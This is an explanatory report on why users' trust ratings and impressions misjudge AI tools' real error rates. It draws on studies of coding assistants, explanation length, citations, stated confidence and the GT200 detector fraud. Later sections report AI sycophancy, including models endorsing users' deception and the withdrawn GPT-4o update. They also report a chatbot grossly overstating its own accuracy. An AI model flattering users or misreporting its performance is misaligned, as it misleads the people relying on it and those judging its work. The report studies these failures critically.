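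An earlier version of the image experiment is just as relevant to the contract firm. The system's accuracy improved, stayed the same or got worse over the three rounds, but this made no significant difference to the results. The researchers dropped the comparison from the new study. People therefore showed no clear response to real changes, even though people doing a similar task reported changes that hadn't happened.

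### What trust questionnaires include

Trust questionnaires often dilute the effect of a change in accuracy, because many of their statements concern something else. Honeycutt and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with three statements adapted from a scale by Madsen and Gregor: that the system performed reliably, that its outputs were as good as a highly competent person's, and that it was easy to follow. If a rise in errors lowered agreement with the first statement by 1.5 points on the seven-point scale and left the other two unchanged, the average would fall by only half a point.

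Madsen and Gregor's full scale covers perceived reliability, technical competence and understandability, as well as faith and personal attachment. All five may matter to someone who studies trust, but only the first two have much to do with how often a tool is right.

One of the best-known questionnaires is the scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has twelve statements, some expressing trust and others distrust, such as "The system is deceptive." Gutzwiller and colleagues (2019) found a positive bias in the scale, so scores tend to overstate trust. If the bias raised every tool's score by the same amount, the scale could still rank tools correctly. But a score above the midpoint would not show that users trusted a tool, let alone that it deserved their trust.

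The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is a short questionnaire built for defence testing. It has separate questions on how well operators understand a system and how well they think it performs, so a manager can see whether a low score comes from confusion or from doubts about performance. The performance score is still based on the operators' opinions.

### How weakly trust predicts reliance

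Trust ratings are also a poor guide to whether staff rely on a tool. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the evidence in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that, on average, the correlation across people between trust and dependence (roughly, reliance) was low. Someone who trusted an automated system more than her colleagues did was not much more likely to depend on it.

Dhuliawala and colleagues used bets instead of asking for ratings partly because Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert had found, in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), that what participants reported differed from what they did.

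The gap arises partly because reliance depends on how people rate themselves as well as the tool. Hutchinson and colleagues found that participants accepted more advice when they thought the aid was more reliable than their own judgement. Suppose two lawyers both think an assistant is 80% accurate, but one thinks she would be right 90% of the time without it and the other 70%. Only the second has a good reason to follow the assistant when it disagrees with her. A period of low reliability also made perceived reliability and acceptance of the aid's advice diverge, so the ratings became a poorer guide to behaviour.

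Trust and reliance can still move together on average. Yin and colleagues found that stated and observed accuracy had broadly the same effects on trust ratings as on how often people followed the model. They compared groups that had received different information. A survey of one firm's staff mostly reflects differences between individuals, where trust and reliance are less closely related.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure good reliance. In their April 2026 review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis identify three approaches:

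- The traditional approach, in ten studies, counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and any rejection of correct advice as under-reliance.
- The appropriateness approach, in another ten, uses the RAIR and RSR rates.
- The dominance approach, in the remaining two, considers whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the person's decision.

These approaches can treat the same event differently. If a lawyer and the assistant both misread a clause and she keeps her answer, the traditional approach counts this as over-reliance, while RAIR and RSR exclude the case because she and the assistant agreed from the start. Two evaluations of the same tool could therefore produce different findings about its users, even if both were done correctly.

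Twenty of the 22 studies also collected users' opinions, most often their confidence in their own decisions. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, so her trust doesn't show that she can recognise its errors. They also found little research on how reliance develops over time. Seven of the studies used a simulated AI.

### When ratings follow reliability best

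Ratings follow reliability best when users learn promptly whether each output was right. Yin and colleagues describe experiments by Yu and colleagues in which people monitored a simulated production line with an automated system that identified faulty items. Nobody told them how accurate the system was, but they received feedback as they worked, and their trust settled at a level that correlated with its accuracy. Participants in the maritime experiments also received feedback after every decision, and their estimates moved towards the truth. In the first half of the speed-dating experiment, by contrast, people saw no results, and their trust varied with the accuracy figure in the instructions.

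Feedback does not guarantee accurate ratings. Players in the betting game learned the result of every bet immediately, but a few confident errors still lowered their bets for the rest of the session. These experiments also differed in tasks, participants and measures, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much difference feedback makes.

The contract firm's staff are in a much worse position to judge the tool's reliability than the people classifying ships, who saw the right answer within moments. Even for those participants, 40 answers were not enough for their estimates to catch up with a large change. A lawyer may not learn that the assistant misread a termination clause until somebody tries to end the contract, and she may have filled in several surveys by then.

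## Errors the user does not notice

The contract firm's lawyers have to find the assistant's mistakes themselves, so the number they know about depends on both how many it makes and how well they catch them.

### How a worse tool can look better

The simplest model multiplies two rates:

noticed error rate = true error rate × detection rate

Suppose the firm tries two AI tools on 1,000 clauses each. Tool A misreads 10% of them, and the lawyers notice 20% of its errors. Tool B misreads 4%, and the lawyers notice 80% of its errors.

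| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 4% |
| Detection rate | 20% | 80% |
| Noticed error rate | 2% | 3.2% |
| Errors noticed | 20 | 32 |
| Errors missed | 80 | 8 |

Tool B is better, but the lawyers notice more of its errors. If they rate the tools by the errors they notice, they will prefer Tool A, which leaves ten times as many mistakes in the finished work. This happens because Tool A makes 2.5 times as many errors as Tool B, but the lawyers are four times as likely to notice an error when Tool B makes it. Whenever the second ratio is larger than the first, the tool that makes more errors will seem more reliable.

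Detection rates can differ this much for ordinary reasons. Tool B might print the original clause next to its summary, so mismatches stand out, while Tool A gives only the summary. Persuasive wording can make errors harder to notice. The kind of explanation a tool gives can also affect how many errors users notice, as it did when participants in a study by Buçinca and colleagues judged photographs of meals.

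A manager who knows only the rate of errors that users notice can't work out the true error rate. A noticed rate of 2% could mean that the tool errs 2% of the time and users notice every error, or that it errs 40% of the time and users notice one error in twenty.

### What twenty uses without a problem show

Many people judge a tool on a few weeks of use. The chance that a user notices nothing wrong in that time is:

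chance of noticing nothing = (1 − true error rate × detection rate)^number of uses

If an AI tool gives a wrong answer 5% of the time and a user notices 20% of those errors, she notices an error in 1% of uses. Over 20 uses, she has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of noticing no errors, but a 64% chance of receiving at least one wrong answer. Among users who noticed no errors, about 56% would have received at least one wrong answer.

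If 50 lawyers used this assistant 20 times each, it would give about 50 wrong answers, and the lawyers would notice about 10 of them. Around 41 of the 50 lawyers could truthfully say they had never noticed an error.

A user's record of noticing no errors is still evidence that an AI tool is reliable, but its strength depends on the share of errors users catch. Suppose a manager wants to know whether an assistant errs 5% or 20% of the time, and a user has noticed no errors in 20 uses. If users catch every error, that record is about 31 times as likely at the 5% error rate as at the 20% rate. If they catch only one in five errors, it is about 1.9 times as likely. A manager who began by thinking the two rates equally probable should then be about 65% sure that the assistant errs 5% of the time, compared with 97% if users caught every error.

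### What the simple model leaves out

The model assumes that users never raise false alarms, which happen when someone thinks a correct answer is wrong. Allowing for them adds a term:

reported error rate = true error rate × detection rate + (1 − true error rate) × false alarm rate

Suppose a tool errs 5% of the time, and the lawyers catch 20% of its errors but also wrongly reject 5% of its correct answers. They will report errors in 5.75% of cases. This is close to the true rate only by coincidence, because more than four-fifths of their reports are mistaken.

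The calculation for 20 uses also assumes that every user is equally likely to notice every error. In practice, a tool may keep making the same kind of mistake, and someone who doesn't know the relevant rule will miss it each time. Suppose one lawyer in five catches every error and the other four catch none. The average detection rate is still 20%, but 87% of the lawyers will notice nothing in 20 uses. The gap widens with further use, because experience with the tool doesn't help people who can't recognise its errors. After 100 uses, 80% of this divided group would have noticed nothing, compared with 37% of equally observant lawyers.

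Errors also differ in how much they matter. Users can easily spot a misspelt company name, which is usually harmless, but they are more likely to overlook a missing notice period, which may be expensive. If they mostly notice harmless errors, their impression of a tool will depend heavily on minor faults such as spelling mistakes.

Finally, the model treats the detection rate as fixed. Someone who has just caught an error may check the next few answers more carefully and find more errors. Her opinion of the tool could then fall even though its error rate hasn't changed.

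### When the evidence never reaches the user

Careful users also miss errors if they never see evidence of them in their work. Einhorn and Hogarth (1978), in *Confidence in Judgment*, argued that people see the results of only some of their decisions, which partly explains why they have so much confidence in judgements that research shows to be poor.

An employer, for example, sees how the people she hired turn out, but not how the people she rejected would have done. If 80% of all applicants could do the job well, she could choose at random and about 80% of her hires would succeed. She might easily conclude that she was a good judge of people.

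Acting on a judgement can also make it come true. A later review, Einhorn and Hogarth's *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), gives the example of a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, they tip more, and he concludes that he was right. To find out whether he can tell, he would have to serve some of the promising customers badly and some of the others well. This would cost him money if his judgement was good, so he has a reason not to try.

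Einhorn and Hogarth combined these factors in a formal model, including how common good outcomes were to begin with, what share of cases a person accepted, and how much acting on the judgement improved the outcome. In the model, people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions. Einhorn and Hogarth also point out that people tend not to look for evidence against their beliefs, which further limits their feedback.

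An AI tool that selects cases for human attention creates the same problem. Suppose the firm's assistant scans 1,000 clauses, 50 of which contain unusual risks. It flags 40 clauses, and 30 of those are risky. The lawyer reads the 40 flagged clauses and finds that the assistant was right about three-quarters of them. She doesn't read the other 960, because the tool is meant to save her that work, so she never learns that 20 of them are risky. If there had been 100 risky clauses and the assistant had flagged the same 40, it would have missed 70% of the risks instead of 40%, but she would have seen the same results.

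Reading a random sample of the unflagged clauses would reveal the problem. Like the waiter's experiment, this check takes time that seems wasted if the tool turns out to be good.

### When experience makes people good judges

A lawyer who has used the assistant for a year may feel that she knows when to doubt it. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, discuss when such feelings deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked well. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for skilled intuition:

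- The situation must contain valid cues, meaning signs that are reliably connected to what is true or what will happen.
- The person must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.

Experienced nurses in neonatal units can meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because a stock's price would already reflect any public information that reliably predicted its rise.

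Feedback can also be quick, clear and misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that people can't use their own confidence to tell whether an intuition is sound. An intuition based on skill feels the same as one based on a rough rule of thumb. Confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, and wrong information can fit together well. A lawyer may suspect a contract summary that contradicts itself, but has no such warning when the summary misreads a clause the same way throughout.

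Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals usually have skill in some parts of their work and not in others. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. By the same reasoning, a lawyer may be excellent at reading contracts but poor at guessing which summaries are wrong when she hasn't read the contracts behind them. Kahneman and Klein were writing about professionals' judgements of cases, so applying their conditions to opinions of software is an inference. That inference suggests that users' ratings deserve more weight as evidence about errors they discover quickly, such as a broken link, than about errors that may not surface for years.

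Users may also notice a smaller share of errors as a tool gets better. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. Suppose an update halves the assistant's error rate from 10% to 5%, and the lawyers, now less vigilant, notice 20% of its errors instead of 50%. They then notice errors in 1% of answers instead of 5%, so the tool seems five times as good, but the share of answers with unnoticed errors falls only from 5% to 4%.

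### A bomb detector that could not detect bombs

The GT200 shows that users can be confident in a device that does not work. The British company Global Technical sold this plastic handgrip with a swivelling antenna to armies and police forces as a detector of explosives and drugs. According to Thai PBS World's *GT200*, Thailand bought 1,354 of them between 2005 and 2010 for more than 1.13 billion baht, with the support of the country's most prominent forensic expert. The device was a fraud, and a British court convicted the company's owner in 2013.

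For *In praise of GT200 bomb detector*, Jehha interviewed a Thai army sergeant who had used the device for three years. The sergeant called it "70-80 percent effective" and said it had never failed him. He had plenty of what looked like evidence. The first time he tried it, it pointed to a plainclothes police officer carrying a pistol. Each day before work, he asked a colleague to hide a bomb in the camp, and he was satisfied when the antenna pointed towards it. He also credited the device with finding a bomb that later exploded.

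He had also seen the device fail, but he blamed himself. When he deliberately went without sleep, it detected nothing, and he concluded that it worked only if the operator was rested and well fed. An operator who explains failures this way can see the device fail repeatedly without trusting it less. He would also never learn of many failures in the field, because a soldier who waves a car through may not find out that it carried explosives.

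Thailand's Science and Technology Ministry tested the GT200, an explosives detector, on 14 February 2010. Reuters' *THAILAND* (2010) describes a blind test with 20 trials. In each trial, the testers put explosives in one of four boxes. The GT200 indicated the right box four times, and guessing would have been right five times on average. Human Rights Watch's *Thailand Stop Using Discredited Explosives Detector* (2010) gives the same result as percentages, 20% against an expected 25%.

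Somebody guessing would get four or fewer right in about 41% of such tests. The result therefore doesn't support the description by Human Rights Watch's Asia director, who called it worse than rolling dice. It does rule out the sergeant's estimate, because a device that found the right box 70% of the time would score four or fewer less than once in 100,000 tests.

A test in Mexico in October 2011 shows why the sergeant's daily checks could have misled him. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís tested two certified military operators who seemed fully confident in the GT200 (*Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector*, 2013). The operators had to find a bag of more than 1,600 amphetamine pills and four bullets in one of eight cardboard boxes. They chose where in the room to put the boxes and signed a statement before the test that the conditions were suitable.

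In the first stage, one soldier hid the bag in plain view, so the other already knew where it was when he searched for it with the GT200. He found it four times out of four. In the second stage, coin tosses decided which box would hold the bag, and neither the searching soldier nor the scientist with him knew the result. The operators found it three times out of 20, when guessing would have found it 2.5 times on average. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís concluded that operators steer the antenna towards the place where they expect to find something, perhaps without realising it.

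As the misses accumulated, the operators said that they were tired, that climbing the stairs had left one of them agitated, that marijuana vapour might have contaminated the boxes, and that the device was picking out the box next to the right one. The manual gave the device's margin of error as two metres, but the boxes stood about six metres apart. The test was not perfectly blind, because the operators swapped roles and could learn some results before the end, but those results couldn't have told them where the bag would be next.

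After the Thai test, the government stopped buying GT200s, but the armed forces kept using the ones they had. Civil rights lawyers told Human Rights Watch that about 10% of arrests of suspected insurgents since 2007 were based on a GT200 reading. Unlike the sergeant, some troops worried that relying on the device put their own safety at risk, according to the Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out* (2010).

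The GT200 is an extreme case, since most AI tools work to some degree. But an operator can honestly vouch for a device that does no better than chance, so confidence alone can't establish that a tool works at all.

### Programmers and security flaws

Programming lets us compare errors that people notice quickly with errors they don't. Code that fails to run usually produces an error message straight away, while insecure code can run normally until somebody attacks it.

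Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people a series of security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three of them could use an AI assistant built on codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI programming model, and 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the internet. About 85% were university students, and the rest were professionals. The researchers graded the solutions to five tasks:

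| Task | Fully secure with AI | Fully secure without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that pattern suggests. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and controlled for experience, the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). When they analysed each task separately in the same way, no difference remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

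After the tasks, participants rated how secure they thought their solutions were. On every task, the people with the assistant gave higher average ratings than those without it. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. However, only two people without the assistant (14%) wrote encryption code that the researchers classed as insecure, so the 2.0 average may mean very little.

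On all five tasks, people who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less than people who wrote insecure code, even though they were all rating the same assistant. On the task about opening files, the average trust rating was 1.5 among people who wrote secure code and 4.0 among those who wrote insecure code. The size of that gap is uncertain because only about four people with the assistant solved the task securely. If the people who miss the assistant's errors rate it highest and are also the majority, a survey average will mostly reflect the opinions of those least able to judge it.

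An error can go unnoticed even when the user tests the code, as happened to one participant. The assistant wrote message-signing code that lacked a necessary line. The participant fixed the omission after seeing an error message, wrote some tests, and submitted the code when it passed them. The tests checked only whether the code worked, so they did not reveal that it was still insecure.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, studied 44 professional developers recruited through a freelancing website. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to set up a secure connection to a server, and the other was to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one came with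 Copilot, and they told every developer that security would be assessed.

On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and their average time was 23 minutes instead of 62. But none of the solutions complete enough for the researchers to assess was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For example, nobody's connection code checked that the server's name matched its security certificate, which helps stop an attacker from impersonating the server.

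After each task, the developers said how far they agreed with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". The totals for the two tasks together are:

| Response | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed or strongly agreed | 31 | 31 |
| Neutral | 10 | 5 |
| Disagreed or strongly disagreed | 3 | 8 |

Developers said their code was secure in about 70% of answers, both with and without Copilot. Fewer admitted to insecure code when they had used Copilot (one against three on the connection task, and two against five on the Gmail task), but Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on these self-assessments. The extra admissions without Copilot may also have come from developers with unfinished code, who had an obvious reason not to call it secure. More than half of those who did the Gmail task unaided failed to get their code working.

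In these answers, developers acknowledged that their solution was insecure in 11 of 88 cases, which suggests a detection rate for security flaws of about 13%. This figure is rough because it counts whole solutions instead of individual flaws and includes some solutions that the researchers could not assess. It is still lower than the 20% in the examples above, even though these developers were professionals who knew that security counted.

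Developers could have found many of the flaws by asking Copilot to look for them. The researchers later returned to 38 of the developers' conversations with Copilot and asked it to review the code for security. It corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the connection code could use an outdated security protocol, and 42% of the missing name checks. It did much worse on the Gmail task, where it failed to address several flaws. During the study itself, only two developers clearly raised security with Copilot on their own initiative. One of them received useful advice about storing credentials but finished without acting on it.

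### Why the two studies disagree

Perry and colleagues concluded that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on either. There are several possible reasons:

- The participants differed. Most of Perry and colleagues' were students, who may be readier to accept an assistant's code than professionals are.
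- GPT-4o is a later and more capable model than codex-davinci-002, so it may no longer have written worse code than people did unaided.
- Mousavi and colleagues' tasks may have been too hard to show a difference. If nobody writes fully secure code without AI, an assistant can't lower the share who do.
- Both studies were small, and the two results may differ partly by chance. A result that isn't significant with 44 people doesn't show that there is no effect.

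The experiments differed in all these ways at once, so they can't show which reason matters most. Both models are also well behind current ones, and neither study gives an error rate for the assistants programmers use now.

The studies disagree about whether AI makes people more overconfident. But many people in both studies thought that insecure code was secure, and Mousavi and colleagues' developers did so just as often when they had written the code themselves. Users can therefore overrate an AI tool's work simply because they can't recognise its errors, even if AI doesn't make them more overconfident.

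Professionals may check more carefully in their own jobs than in a two-hour experiment. Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, interviewed 27 software professionals with an average of almost 15 years in the industry. The professionals generally mistrusted AI suggestions and said they checked them much as they would check code written by a person. That is a reason to expect experienced staff to catch more errors, but the interviews relied on their own accounts and did not measure how many they caught. A developer who doesn't know that a connection needs a name check will miss its absence whether a colleague or Copilot wrote the code.

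## Answer features that raise confidence without raising accuracy

A lawyer who can't tell whether a summary of a tax clause is right has to decide whether to use it based on other cues, such as how long it is, whether it gives reasons or cites anything, how sure it sounds, and whether it agrees with what she already thought. A cue is informative only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. When people respond to an uninformative cue, adding more of it raises their confidence without changing the error rate.

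### Getting an answer at all

People can become more confident just because a tool has offered an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants faced difficult questions that they could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong.

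With AI available, people almost stopped declining to answer, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They answered more questions but were correct about a third as often as without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people sought and followed the advice less and declined to answer more often, though still far less often than without AI.

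The advice was always wrong, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show what would happen with an ordinary tool. But the advice still made people much more confident.

### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of length. In their first experiment, described earlier, people saw language models' ordinary explanations and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In the second, 179 people each rated 40 answers, with explanations that varied across three lengths and three levels of stated certainty. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest had about nine words and gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

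People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. The evidence for both differences was strong (Bayes factors of over 100 and 25, respectively). The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where guessing gives 0.5, and there was moderate evidence of no real difference between the two.

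One reason may be that most of an explanation can be true even when the answer is wrong. An explanation for a wrong answer to a physics question can still describe the conservation of momentum correctly, and a reader who recognises that part may give the answer credit for it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations shallowly and used length as a rough guide. On questions from GPT-3.5, people who expected to score above 50% on a topic did little better than everyone else, with an AUC of 0.600 against 0.579, and there was no evidence that the difference was real.

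These were multiple-choice and trivia questions. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) examined longer, open-ended answers. Over three rounds, three evaluators assessed answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. They tended to treat long answers and long lists of references as signs of quality, and they rarely complained about irrelevant material. But length varied widely for reasons unrelated to quality. Answers to one question about refunds for delayed buses ranged from 386 to 1,551 words.

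The questions in the last round contained traps. One asked what had changed in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini stated that the charter did not exist, then listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators reported the problem. They were academics who study communication technology, and they knew the purpose of the study. However, all three belonged to the research team, and the study was mostly qualitative, so it is better evidence that such oversights happen than of how often they happen.

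### Wording that matches the model's uncertainty

In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, stated certainty affected people's ratings even more clearly than length did. People gave the highest ratings to answers introduced with "I am sure", lower ratings to "I am somewhat sure", and the lowest to "I am not sure". The researchers had varied the wording independently of how likely the model was to be right, so the wording gave people no information about accuracy.

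Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording did match its internal confidence. A language model assigns its answer a probability that users normally don't see. For GPT-3.5, the researchers kept ratings of "not sure" explanations only where that probability was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" explanations only where it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" explanations only where it was above 75%.

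The table compares people's ratings with the models' own probabilities. Calibration error is the expected calibration error explained earlier, so 0.26 means stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's own probabilities | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
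| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUC: model's own probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC: people, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC: people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Steyvers and colleagues define the "calibration gap" as the difference between people's calibration and the model's, which is not the same as mean confidence minus accuracy. The "discrimination gap" is the corresponding difference in AUC. Matching the wording of answers to the model's confidence narrowed both gaps for all three models.

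The size of the calibration gap depended heavily on the task. With GPT-3.5, people's calibration error was 16 points worse than the model's, but with GPT-4o mini, which answered short trivia questions, it was only about 2 points worse. Some of the overconfidence may also come from the researchers' choice of questions, which included many that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the full set of 5,000. Someone who knew roughly how well the model usually performed would have looked overconfident on the harder questions.

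The reported benefit of matched wording is also somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data they used to measure it. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's AUC was 0.65 and their calibration error was 0.20, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. Matched wording improved their ratings but did not make these answers more accurate. They could tell that the model was probably wrong, but they didn't know the right answer. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A lawyer who doubts a summary is in a better position because she can read the contract.

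### Citations

Many AI tools now cite sources, partly so that users can check the answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what doctors do with such citations. They built an assistant called CORA, which answers questions by searching dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and shows the passages it used.

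Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, making 736 decisions in total. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. None of them learned during the session whether CORA had been right.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The tool helped almost five times as often as it hurt, so physicians had reason to think well of it.

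The harm was concentrated in some cases. Chanda and colleagues split the decisions by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer, and used RAIR and RSR, the two rates of appropriate reliance introduced earlier.

| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician first wrong: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
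| CORA wrong, physician first right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own answer when they saw no support for a wrong one, but they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the wrong one. The cited passages in these cases could be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer was correct.

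The second row covers only 48 decisions, so the percentages are imprecise. The study also can't show that the citations caused the physicians to change their minds. They rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. Testing whether citations change minds would require an experiment that randomly attached good or bad citations to the same answers. Chanda and colleagues mention earlier work that came closer to this, in which citations raised people's stated trust in AI answers even when the citations were randomly selected. However, the participants were not experts, and the work measured trust, not decisions.

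The errors the physicians missed were mostly ones that seemed well supported. Users are least likely to remember such errors as a problem, so a manager reading a survey may not learn of them.

### Confidence stated by the tool

Some tools show a confidence figure or label with each answer. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, described earlier, most people failed to notice when these figures were too high or too low. People's own accuracy improved by 11.9 percentage points when the figures were accurate, but by only 7.2 points when they were too high and 6.5 points when they were too low. Inflated figures led people to accept more wrong advice, while figures that were too low led them to reject more good advice.

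Li and colleagues then ran a second experiment with another 126 people. This time they told participants at the start whether the AI's stated confidence was too high, too low or accurate, and gave them feedback on ten practice tasks. About three-quarters of those whose AI was overconfident or underconfident now recognised the problem, but their gains in accuracy hardly improved. The gains were 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one, neither significantly different from those in the first experiment.

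The warning about the figures also lowered people's trust in the AI's predictions, even though the predictions were no less accurate. Among people who saw inflated figures, the average rating of trust in the predictions was 5.2 without the warning and 4.4 with it. The trust ratings therefore did not reflect a real fault in the first experiment and exaggerated it in the second.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could revise their answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. Its stated confidence fitted the answer on eight puzzles (high when right, low when wrong), did not fit on seven (high when wrong, low when right), and was moderate on five. The researchers also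 asked people how useful they found the advice, a question similar to those in satisfaction surveys.

When the confidence fitted, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. When it didn't, accuracy rose by only 2 points. A rating of usefulness that followed real usefulness should have shown a large difference between the two. Instead, on a four-point scale, the averages were:

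| Advice | Average usefulness rating |
|---|---|
| Confidence fitted the answer | 2.21 |
| Confidence did not fit the answer | 2.09 |
| High confidence | 2.48 |
| Low confidence | 1.87 |

The gap between high and low confidence was about five times the gap between fitting and misleading confidence. The smaller gap was also statistically significant, so people seem to have noticed the misleading confidence slightly. But everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles could explain part of either gap.

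Fregosi and colleagues discuss a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, which found that making an AI appear more confident than it was could sometimes improve people's accuracy. This is plausible when the AI is more accurate than its users and they ignore it too often. A developer might therefore inflate a tool's confidence for good reasons, and users would have no way of knowing it was inflated.

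A tool's description of its own performance can be badly wrong even when nobody has distorted it. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a test in which chatbots had to identify sketches. On average, Gemini identified fewer than one of the 20 sketches correctly, but afterwards estimated that it had got 14.4 right. This was an older model, and newer ones may estimate their own accuracy better.

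Users may also perceive confidence that the tool never expressed. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments with 506 people. Participants watched humans and AI systems make choices and judged how confident each seemed. They thought the AI was more confident even when its behaviour was identical to the human's. The effect appeared for visual judgements and general knowledge, but was smaller for recognising emotions. A further manipulation showed that the effect came from people's existing beliefs about what the AI could do. If the contract firm's lawyers expect software to be good at finding clauses, the assistant may seem confident to them before it has done anything to justify that impression.

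### Agreement with the user

An answer can also win approval by telling people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Participants who used a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments don't give an error rate, because personal conflicts have no agreed correct answer, but they do show that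 people gave higher ratings to more one-sided advice.

A similar problem arose in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

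Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small share of users and compared their responses with those of users on the old version. The results suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were worried mainly about its tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

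In this case, users approved of a change that the developer soon judged serious enough to reverse. The case doesn't show that expert impressions are generally reliable, because nobody writes about the times a tester felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. A test designed to detect sycophancy would have been better evidence than either group's opinion.

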